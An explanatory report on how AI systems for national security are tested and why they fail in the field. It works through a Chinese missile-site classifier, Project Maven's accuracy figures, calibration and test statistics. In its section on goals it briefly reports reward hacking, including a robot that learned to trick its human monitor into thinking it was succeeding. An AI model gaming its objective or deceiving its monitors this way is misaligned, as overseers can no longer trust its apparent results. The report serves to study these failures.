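# Testing and Evaluating AI Systems for National Security: Predicting and Preventing Failures

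## What does it mean to test an AI system for national-security use?

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) means gathering and judging evidence about how a system behaves. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long done this with aircraft, radars and missiles before fielding them (giving them to the units that will use them). They now have to do it with systems that contain artificial intelligence, and some of the old methods work poorly on these systems. The public record of this work is most complete for the United States.

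A satellite-image classifier from the University of Missouri is a good first example because, although the network is now outdated, the team published nearly every count a tester would want. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes using it to search roughly 90,000 square kilometres of China's south-east coast. A missile site is typically a ring of four to six launch pads around a command post. The launchers are vehicles that drive onto the pads, raise their tubes and drive off again. The classifier takes a square of imagery about 250 metres on a side and returns a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the square contains a site.

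### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the code

A programmer could have written the search by hand, as a rule that flags any place where four to six round clearings form a ring and a road joins them. A tester who read that rule would know that it misses a site whose clearings form a half-circle. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls such programs procedural AI and treats them as "just software", for which standard software testing is enough.

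The Missouri classifier is a neural network with about 48 million numerical weights and no such rule. During training, a computer set the weights by running through example pictures labelled "site" or "no site", known as the training data, and adjusting the weights whenever the output was wrong. The team had pictures of 94 Chinese sites from outside the search area, plus four pictures of other ground five kilometres from each site. They expanded these to about 4.5 million pictures by rotating, mirroring and shifting them and turning some grey.

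Someone who read all 48 million of the network's weights would learn almost nothing about how it would handle half-circular sites. The network did flag a half-circular site on the coast facing Taiwan, which was unlike any of the hundred-odd others in the Chinese collection. Nobody could have predicted from the weights whether it would succeed or fail.

The guidebook gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many components of this kind. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter those outputs, the models are opaque, they have very many parameters, and they depend heavily on their training data. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon, argued that it becomes harder to generalise from tested cases to untested ones. A tester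 who knows the hand-written rule can try a few pictures on either side of each threshold and reason about the rest. With the network, each result shows only how it handles the picture tested, and it is unclear how far that result applies to other pictures.

Even identifying the systems that need this testing has been difficult. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, it got no replies, although its own count found several hundred that did.

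### Misses, false alarms and a long coast

Testers measure a classifier on test data, examples that they have kept out of training. The Missouri team cut its collection into five parts, trained on four, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. A miss is a real site that the network passes over, and a false alarm is a flag on a square with no site in it. Two ratios follow:

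- recall = sites found ÷ (sites found + misses)
- precision = sites found ÷ (sites found + false alarms)

The network's recall was 96.7%, and it correctly rejected 99.7% of the empty squares. The average of those two figures, 98.2%, is the paper's headline accuracy.

One test picture in five showed a site, but sites are much rarer along the coast. The search covered 19.7 million overlapping squares and 16 real sites. If each site appears in about a dozen squares, about ten squares in every million show one. At the rates above, the network would flag nine or ten of those, along with 0.3% of the empty squares, or about 3,000 false alarms per million. Precision would fall from about 99% on the test data to about a third of one per cent, even though the network had not changed.

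The actual run used a much stricter threshold and still gave a similar result. It produced 9,278 alarms, which another program grouped into 2,079 candidate locations. Every alarm had a confidence of 99% or more, but 16 sites can account for only a few hundred of them. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and over this landscape it was very poor.

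Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) note in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* that a detector with 99% accuracy can make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. They replaced an earlier network with a newer one, which found all 16 sites but also raised 338 false alarms, a precision of 4.5%. Then they added separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles. One way of combining the detectors left 15 sites and 11 false alarms, while another kept all 16 sites with 39 false alarms.

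The better choice depends on who receives the list. An analyst who will look at every picture should take the 55 candidates, because that list misses no real sites, but an officer who passes alarms straight to a strike planner could not accept 39 false detections of missile batteries. Both results probably make the method look better than it is, since Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and picked the best on the same 16 sites.

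### From the model to the unit that uses it

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in real use. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, says that both definitions stay the same when the system contains AI, but that both jobs get harder.

Suppose the specification requires the classifier to find 95% of missile sites less than 250 metres across in pictures with one-metre resolution. The limits on size and resolution are part of the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions for the system's use. Testing on held-out pictures is a reasonable way to check whether the classifier meets this specification. But the team's examples include inactive sites as well as active ones, because launchers move and a single picture of empty pads cannot show whether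 a site is in use. A planner choosing a route for aircraft tonight needs to know where the missiles are tonight, so the classifier could pass verification comfortably and still be of little help to her.

Developmental testing happens during design and building, to find and fix faults. Operational testing puts the system in front of typical users in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, reports that the boundary between the two has blurred for AI, partly because developers keep changing the software after fielding. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), divides testing more finely, into tests of the model, its integration into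 a system, its fit with the people who use it, and its performance in representative missions against realistic adversaries. The Missouri classifier got through roughly three of these four kinds of test.

Tests of the model alone are cheap, but their results depend heavily on the choice of pictures. Cannaday and colleagues' detector for launcher vehicles had a recall of 99.7% when the empty examples were ordinary nearby ground. Recall fell to 97.5% when they added pictures of empty launch pads and of missiles, which look rather like launchers. Small samples also make the results less reliable. Each round of the 2017 tests used about 19 sites, a fifth of the 94, so one extra miss lowered that round's recall by about five percentage points.

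When a model is part of a larger system, other parts can fail. The program that grouped the alarms discarded any alarm without neighbours, on the assumption that isolated alarms were noise. One real site had set off only one alarm, with 99.999% confidence. The program discarded it, so none of the six people who reviewed the candidates saw the site. Testing the network alone could not have revealed this failure, because the network had detected the site correctly.

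The people who review an AI system's candidates also make errors. Four novices took about 42 minutes on average to review the candidates, while three more practised students took about 60 hours to search the same coast by eye. Both groups scored about 90% on a measure that combines precision and recall. This is the useful comparison because, as the National Academies point out, users will judge an AI system against what they had before it. The novices' results varied widely, though. The candidates included 15 of the 16 sites, but one novice accepted only 11 of them.

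The classifier was never used in a real unit. If it had been, updates would have come quickly. The newer network of 2020 cut the list of candidates from 2,079 to 354. That is a great improvement, but the network is a different system, so the reviewers' 2017 results do not apply to it. Users in the field also have no correct answers to check a system's output against. The National Academies therefore want fielded systems to include instruments that log their performance, although a log of alarms will not include the sites that raised no alarm.

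### An assurance case for the classifier

Testers still have to show why these results justify relying on the system. They can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that the system is fit for a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes this structure for AI agents, but it suits an image classifier equally well. The claim states what must hold, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why observations under test conditions support the claim about the system in use. The paper warns that without a sound argument, claims and evidence produce only the appearance of assurance.

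One example is the claim that experienced analysts who use the system will find at least nine in ten of the missile sites on a stretch of Chinese coast within a working day. The main evidence is that two experienced reviewers each confirmed 15 of 16 sites, with no false alarms, in an hour or less. The claim must be limited to experienced analysts because the novices averaged 86%, which is below that threshold. The argument then needs four steps.

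| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|
| The network responds when a site is in the picture | Recall of 96.7% on Chinese sites outside the search area | A new layout, camouflage, or a site wider than the 250-metre window |
| The other software passes the alarm on | 15 of 16 sites reached the screen | Any site that sets off a single alarm vanishes |
| The analyst recognises the site | Two experienced reviewers accepted all 15 | A tired or new analyst; one of the two reviewers was an author of the study, who had prepared the briefing material |
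| The 16 known sites are all the sites there are | Three people searched the coast by eye, six checked the candidates, and nobody found a seventeenth | A site that escapes both people and network counts as neither a hit nor a miss |

The last row worries me more as a flaw in the counting than as a software fault, and more testing on the same pictures would not fix it.

The answer key contains only sites that people can recognise from above, and the training examples came from the same pool. The evidence therefore supports a claim only about visible sites.

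Richard and colleagues also distinguish between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing generates the data, such as 15 sites out of 16. Evaluation is the judgement of whether that result meets stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement alongside need, cost and schedule.

### What sets security uses apart

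Much of this would also apply to a program that counts swimming pools, but a national-security system has adversaries who can adapt to it. An air force that learned of the 250-metre window could space its launch pads more widely or build dozens of decoys. As Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, "The adversary always gets a vote." Porter and colleagues would have testers measure how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit the system and how quickly its owners can counter it, instead of using fixed lists of known tricks.

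Data are scarce and often secret. The Missouri team started from a network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs, because 94 missile sites were too few to train one from scratch. It could publish its counts because it used commercial pictures and an open list of sites. When the pictures or targets are classified, far fewer people can check the labels or repeat the test. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers.

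The most important events are also the rarest. With sixteen sites on a long coast, a tester can at least make a crude count. But there may be no pictures at all of launchers preparing to fire a first salvo, so the tester has to stage the event, simulate it or reason from something similar.

Wartime conditions may also differ from test conditions. The Missouri archive shows a coast at peace, with prepared sites in their usual places, but mobile launchers are designed to leave those sites. This difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. Live trials cannot always close the gap, because some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues suggest treating these systems as hospitals treat junior doctors. The system would do its least risky task under supervision, while its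 supervisors record what it would have done on riskier ones and widen its duties as the record improves.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recognized many of these difficulties in March 2021, when its final report warned that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed". Two years later, the National Academies endorsed the commission's call for continuous testing and found that the Air Force was still testing AI largely by ad hoc methods. They also held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft, which is in slight tension with "entirely new". In 2020, Porter and colleagues had distinguished more precisely between what is new and what is not. Testers still have to choose the tasks, the outcomes to measure, the conditions likely to affect them, and test points that allow inferences about performance across those conditions.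 Testers can attempt all of this for the Missouri classifier, but the inferences do not hold reliably.

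## Why do AI systems that pass their tests fail in the field?

A test result describes how a system behaves under the test conditions, which rarely last long in the field. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) sort the resulting failures into three groups. In a robustness failure, an abnormal or unexpected input makes the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system works towards something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

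The Missouri missile-site classifier could fail in all three ways. Snow on the launch pads might cause it to fail, its training examples don't distinguish inactive sites from active ones, and users can't easily tell when it starts missing sites.

The grouping describes accidents well but is less useful for explaining why the tests didn't reveal the problem beforehand. Some of the most common reasons lie in how the testers put their data together, which doesn't fit naturally into the grouping. Most of the brief's cases are also fictional, though real incidents inspired most of them, so they show how failures could happen but don't measure how often they do.

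### New places, weather and sensors

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It is dangerous because nothing in training controls what a network does with kinds of images that were not in its training data. Testers who set aside a fifth of the collected images for testing will not see the problem, because those images show the same terrain in the same season, taken with the same cameras, as the training images.

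The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study, describes several ways the data can change. A model with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in those conditions. Landscapes change slowly, and dirt builds up on sensors. Even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data, and nobody may think to retest the model because the model itself has not changed. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written partly in the Pentagon's AI office, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that testers revalidate a system periodically or when an event calls for it.

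The best-documented military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data and helps staff choose targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China that much of the early training video came from drones over the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, or anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

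The Maven team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, and the scores began to rise. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview, discuss how staff called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms overnight. So engineers can often repair the damage from a shift if they have images from the new conditions. They may have very few in the first days of a war, when planners most want the speed that AI offers.

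The project has had the same difficulty in the Pacific. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the algorithms run on video from boats with a single camera, where a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking. More training images would help only up to a point, and adding a second lens to the boat might help more.

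SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) holds that computer vision for imagery is mature and that the problem is adoption rather than innovation. The claim concerns two tasks, detecting changes from a known baseline and tracking objects over time. It is plausible for a military base that satellites have photographed for years, but Maven's record in the Philippines and Ukraine counts against extending it to places where no baseline exists yet.

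### What the Maven accuracy figures measured

Public debate usually relies on one set of numbers, which Air Force Times repeated in March 2026 and attributed to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. By these numbers, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the 84% is for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. That unit had been trying out Maven for targeting since 2020, so its analysts may not be typical.

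Neither account explains how the testers counted or gives the mix of test conditions. "Correctly identified" could mean the share of real objects that the model found or the share of its detections that were right. The mix of conditions can also greatly change the headline figure. If a model identifies 70% of objects in clear weather and 30% in bad weather, it will score 60% when a quarter of the test pictures come from bad weather and 40% when three quarters do.

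An earlier test used a better-defined measure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the results from an October 2021 talk by Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps. The AI alone had a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was wrong. Humans alone reached about 85%. When the AI showed humans where to look, they reached over 95% and took about an hour instead of more than five. Analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres and could quickly reject the false detections. The same model would be useless, or worse, if its output went directly to a weapon without that human check.

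The human figures from 2021 and 2024 are so close that they may come from similar exercises. If so, the model improved from 44% to 60% in about three years, but the public accounts give too little detail to establish that. The human figures also seem to conflict with Manson's report that Maven's developers struggled to judge the algorithms partly because they had no human baseline, though the corps may have measured its analysts only later. The developers also objected to comparing the algorithms with humans, since the algorithms could search areas that no human team could cover.

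Reports of Maven's first deployments seem to contradict each other. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes special operators in Somalia who found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

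Both reports could be accurate. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the model marks 80 of them along with 120 rocks, huts and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its detections are wrong. A developer could honestly report the 80% figure, while the operator, who sees only the screen, would see mostly false detections.

| Setting | Model alone | People |
|---|---|---|
| First week of combat trials (Trajectory Magazine) | about 80% "accuracy" | not given |
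| Somalia (Kraus) | more than half of detections wrong | not given |
| 18th Airborne Corps test, 2021 (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | 44% precision | about 85%; over 95% with AI cues |
| Philippines (The Wire China) | 30% or lower | not given |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining (The Wire China) | 10–30% | not given |
| Pentagon data published in 2024 (Air Force Times) | about 60%; under 30% in bad conditions | 84% |

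More recent official statements are more favourable. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, lists among the programme's successes that its models have improved "to meet or exceed human" performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. To compare that claim with the 60% figure, a reader would need to know the places, weather and humans involved. The agency has also begun to accredit models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that it has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them within Maven.

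### Confidence and the Air Force experiment

A US Air Force experiment described in 2021 suggests that users cannot count on a model to give low confidence to its wrong answers. If it did, they could ignore those answers or look at the picture themselves, and a model that is wrong 40% of the time would be less of a problem.

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program. The Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking at several missiles from almost overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was about 90%. He blamed the choice of training data.

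Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual results. To measure it, testers collect many outputs with known answers and group them by confidence, for instance from 85% to 95%. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were correct. If 200 detections have a confidence of about 90%, a well-calibrated model gets about 180 of them right, while a model with the success rate Simpson described would get 50.

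Testers often combine the groups into one number, the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of outputs in the group) × (gap between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 95%, and 540 (90%) are right. It gives 300 a confidence of 70%, and 180 (60%) are right. It gives the last 100 a confidence of 50%, and 50 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5, 10 and 0 percentage points. Weighted by each group's share of the detections, they give a calibration error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 6 points. Simpson's rounded figures, taken as a single group, give a gap of 65 points.

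A small calibration error does not make a model useful. A detector that was right a quarter of the time and always reported 25% confidence would have no calibration error, but its confidence would not help an analyst choose which detections to check. Distribution shift can also affect calibration, just as it affects accuracy. Developers can rescale a model's confidence to match its results on a test set, but a model rescaled on oblique pictures could still be badly overconfident about overhead ones.

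A typical classifier can report high confidence on a strange picture because of how it computes confidence. The network scores each label on its list, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, even when the picture is unlike anything in the training data. Designers can add a label for "none of these", but they cannot train the network on every unfamiliar thing. The National Academies conclude that AI models cannot reliably detect when inputs fall outside their training data. In Simpson's experiment, hiding every detection below 80% confidence would probably have removed few of the errors.

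The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. With two settings for each, eight combinations are possible, but Simpson describes only two. The angle is a likely cause, since a missile has a different outline from the side than from above, but his account cannot rule out the other changes. He also gave rounded figures from memory at a public event and did not say how many pictures there were. *Air Force Times* later described the 25% as a result "in real conditions", which is an overstatement because it came from a trial of an experimental program.

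The test was successful because it exposed the fault before any unit depended on the program. Simpson did not think the result was a reason to stop pursuing AI for finding targets. That is fair if the developers train with overhead pictures and then test at angles they have not used in training. If they only add overhead pictures and repeat the same two tests, they will learn little about how the program handles other unfamiliar angles.

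### Shortcuts, copies and wrong labels

The program in Simpson's account did well until conditions changed. Sometimes a good score is misleading even for the conditions of the test.

One cause is that a model learns a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. Suppose that every training picture of a rocket launcher shows sand and every picture without one shows forest. A network can then get a perfect score by detecting sand. Training does not penalise this, because it rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them, and a test on pictures from the same collection will not reveal it. Maven's sharp drop in accuracy against the green background of the Philippines is consistent with such a shortcut, but the objects there were also new, so the accuracy figures alone cannot show that a shortcut was the cause.

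Arnold and Toner offer a fictional case that shows how a test can fail to reveal a system's reliance on a shortcut. A company fits its driverless taxis with software that brakes when it detects a face near the windscreen. To show that it works, engineers step in front of speeding taxis, and the taxis stop. Then city buses start carrying advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and taxis across the country brake for his printed face. The engineers had tested the software only with real people, so a face detector passed a test meant for a pedestrian detector. The brief cites a 2018 BBC report of a real Chinese system that mistook a face in a bus advertisement for a real person.

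Testers can look for shortcuts by breaking the link between launchers and their usual surroundings. They can put launchers on grass, cover the launcher and see whether the label stays the same, or add pictures of sites that match a launcher site in everything but the launcher. Cannaday and colleagues did something similar when they added empty launch pads to their examples of ground without a launcher. But testers have to think of a shortcut before they can test for it, and they won't be able to see some of them, such as a faint pattern that one camera leaves on every picture.

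Overlap between training and test data raises the score more directly. If a test picture is also in the training set, the network can get it right from memory. Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but near-copies are harder. The Missouri team had thousands of altered versions of each of its roughly 470 original pictures. If the team had put a random fifth of these in the test set, almost every test picture would have had near-copies in the training set. The team instead split the pictures by site, so that each test used only sites the network had not seen in training.

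Drone video needs the same precaution because two frames a second apart are nearly identical. Dividing the data by frame would produce a high score that means little. Dividing by flight is better, and dividing by region or season comes closer to testing what a commander would want to know. But each stricter division leaves fewer independent examples, and military collections are already small. The Defense One article points out that it is much easier to photograph pedestrians from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. This can create another overlap if the originals used to generate training pictures are also in the test set.

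The labels can also be wrong. Maven's managers first asked volunteers from the armed services to label the imagery, but Manson reports that their work was poor and inconsistent, and that some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms then did the job with mixed success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Labels are used both to train a network and to score its tests, so if labellers regularly mistake a decoy for a launcher, a network that repeats their mistake will score higher than one that identifies the decoy correctly.

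### When the goal leaves something out

A system can do exactly what its developers asked and still fail. Training needs a goal that a computer can calculate, such as the number of wrong labels or points won in a game, and this goal is usually a stand-in for what people want. For example, along the Chinese coast, about ten squares in a million showed a missile site. A classifier trained only to minimize errors could reject every square and be right 99.999% of the time.

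Arnold and Toner call it reward hacking when a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. Researchers have seen this repeatedly in the lab. An AI-controlled boat in a video game learned to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding. These cases were easy to spot because someone was watching and knew what success looked like.

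The paper's fictional power company has a fault that is harder to catch. Its software raises and lowers the output of generating plants to maximise profit, and its objective does not include wear on the turbines. This matters little in ordinary weather. During a long heat wave, however, electricity prices soar, the software changes the plants' output again and again, and dozens of turbines break in the fifth week. Testers who compared the software with its specification would have passed it, because the specification was to maximise profit. Validation might have found the fault, but only if someone had thought to test five weeks of extreme heat.

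Manson reports that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so commanders could not use them to assess battle damage. Distribution shift could explain this, since wrecked tanks were probably rare in the training data. But if the labellers had put every tank under a single label, the model did what it was trained to do. Tests using that label would measure whether the model could find tanks, but not whether it could help a commander decide whether to fire again.

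### Faults where the model joins other equipment

Engineers then have to connect the model to cameras, radios, displays and older software, and each connection can introduce a fault that was absent when they tested the model alone. In the Missouri search, a separate grouping program discarded a site that the network had found. Kapusta and colleagues list older military systems, time limits on computation and rules of engagement among the obstacles to integration. They also warn about dividing the testing among specialists. A cybersecurity team and a safety board can each approve a system by their own criteria while neither checks how misleading sensor data, including data planted by an enemy, would affect a robot's movements.

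Maven's developers met these problems when they tried to put target recognition on drones, using algorithms adapted from ones that had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks. Manson told Bateman that target recognition has not succeeded on these drones. She gives several reasons, including late delivery of the algorithms, rivalry inside the bureaucracy and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone. Showing that an algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer is therefore little evidence that it will do so on a particular drone, with that drone's camera and processor.

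The data feeding a model can be wrong even when every component works as designed. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a chemical plant uses a model to judge from sensor readings whether it is safe to open the exhaust vents. A windstorm damages several sensors, the model continues to report "safe", and chlorine escapes through the open vents. Out-of-date target data can do similar harm. Air Force Times reports that former officials suspect this happened in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

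Integration faults often become failures of assurance, because the people in charge see only the final output. The plant's operators saw the word "safe" and had no sign that the readings behind it were wrong. Arnold and Toner expect severe accidents to be more likely when a system is complex, when it acts too fast for people to intervene, when its users are untrained or distracted, and when competition tempts an organisation to test less thoroughly. They also warn about systems that run the same model in many places at once. Every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, and a flaw in a shared recognition model would affect every command that uses that model.

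Organisations commonly check a model in use by reviewing a small sample of its decisions by hand. Arnold and Toner warn that even if such a sample shows acceptable behaviour on average, it cannot give confidence about extreme cases.

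## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Testers need to run more tests to rule out rarer failures. If a system gets one decision in twenty wrong, testers who check 50 of its decisions by hand will still find no errors about one time in thirteen.

Suppose a system fails each test with the same unknown probability p, and no test's result affects another's. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A long run of passes would be unlikely if p were large. By convention, testers rule out every p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

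upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |
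| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance if the failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the system is good. Suppose that, of 100 candidate systems, ten never fail and ninety fail 1% of the time. All ten good systems pass 299 tests, but so do four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the systems with a clean record are bad.

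This standard is also difficult for good systems to meet. To have an 80% chance of passing all 299 tests, a system must fail no more than about once in 1,340 tries, which is about one-thirteenth of the claimed maximum rate.

The last column of the table comes from the probability of seeing at most one failure, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). Testers have to choose their rule in advance. If they plan 299 tests, see one failure and then extend the run to 473, they have given the system two chances to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass the evaluation about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers retrain the network to fix the fault, the testers have to start the count again from zero.

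By these figures, the Missouri search for Chinese missile sites is weaker evidence than it seemed. The newer network found all 16 sites, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%. The experienced reviewers confirmed 15 of the 16, so their miss rate could be as high as 26%. To support the claim that such analysts will find nine sites in ten, the test would have needed 29 sites with no misses, or 46 with one.

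### Many images from few flights

Real tests are rarely independent. If a detector misses a truck in one frame of drone video, it will probably miss the truck in the next.

The correlation r measures how alike two results from the same flight are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for results that always agree. Take m images from each flight. In the variance of their total, each image contributes its own variance, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a share r of that amount. The total variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what independent images would give, and n images are worth only

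n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A thousand images from ten flights, with a correlation of 0.2 within each flight, are worth 1,000 ÷ 20.8, or about 48. A thousand clean independent tests would put the failure rate below 0.3%, while 48 would put it below about 6%. The 6% is only a rough guide, because the formula describes the precision of an average and the exact bound depends on how failures cluster within flights.

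More images from the same ten flights would hardly help, because together they can never be worth more than 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50, independent images. A thousand images spread over 100 flights would be worth 357. So a test office with money to spend should pay for more flights before it pays to label more images from the same ones.

If no test fails, every result is the same, and testers cannot estimate the correlation r from their own data. They have to take it from earlier tests or similar systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a method that doesn't require a known r. It adds a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the run before it failed. Assessors then state how confident they are that one failure makes the next more likely or less likely.

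### Scarce launchers and plentiful empty ground

When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can swamp the true finds, as it did along the Chinese coast. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sites hold a missile launcher, and that a detector finds 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm at 1% of the other sites. It finds 95 launchers and flags 999 empty sites, so fewer than 9% of its flags are right. In general,

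precision = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate (the share of sites with a launcher), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half the flags to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Showing that it had done so would take about 3,150 empty sites in a row without a false alarm.

That is feasible, because empty ground is easy to photograph. Finding enough launchers is harder. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, testers need to run the system on 59 launchers without a miss, but the whole area contains only 100, and the developers will want some of those for training. Testers will often have a precise estimate of such a system's false-alarm rate but only a very rough one of its miss rate.

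Test records should therefore separate misses from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its planned move or to intervene. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two false alarms and two misses. A coarse log would record four failures but not their types. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

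Their example also shows why assessors have to judge each result carefully. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the reconstruction can be wrong. The same problem would arise with a system that steers a ship around suspected mines.

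### Choosing which conditions to test

Since tests are expensive, testers try to learn more from each one. In a designed experiment, they vary several conditions at once in a balanced pattern, so that they can separate the effects. Major General Simpson's two target-recognition trials could not do this, but four well-chosen ones might have:

| Trial | Sensor | Angle | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
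| 1 | First | Oblique | One |
| 2 | First | Overhead | Several |
| 3 | Second | Oblique | Several |
| 4 | Second | Overhead | One |

Each setting appears in two trials, and each pair of settings appears together in one. Testers can compare the average of the two overhead trials with the average of the two oblique ones because both groups include the same sensors and missile counts.

This works only if the conditions act separately. Suppose the program failed only when it saw several missiles from overhead. It would fail in trial 2, and anyone comparing averages would blame the first sensor as much as the angle and the crowding, although the sensor had nothing to do with it. Running all eight combinations would expose the mistake. With ten conditions instead of three, running every combination would take 1,024 trials.

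Neural networks make the assumption riskier. The Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment warns in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that testers can estimate performance between test points only when they can describe how it varies with conditions, and that machine learning has no underlying theory that would let them describe this.

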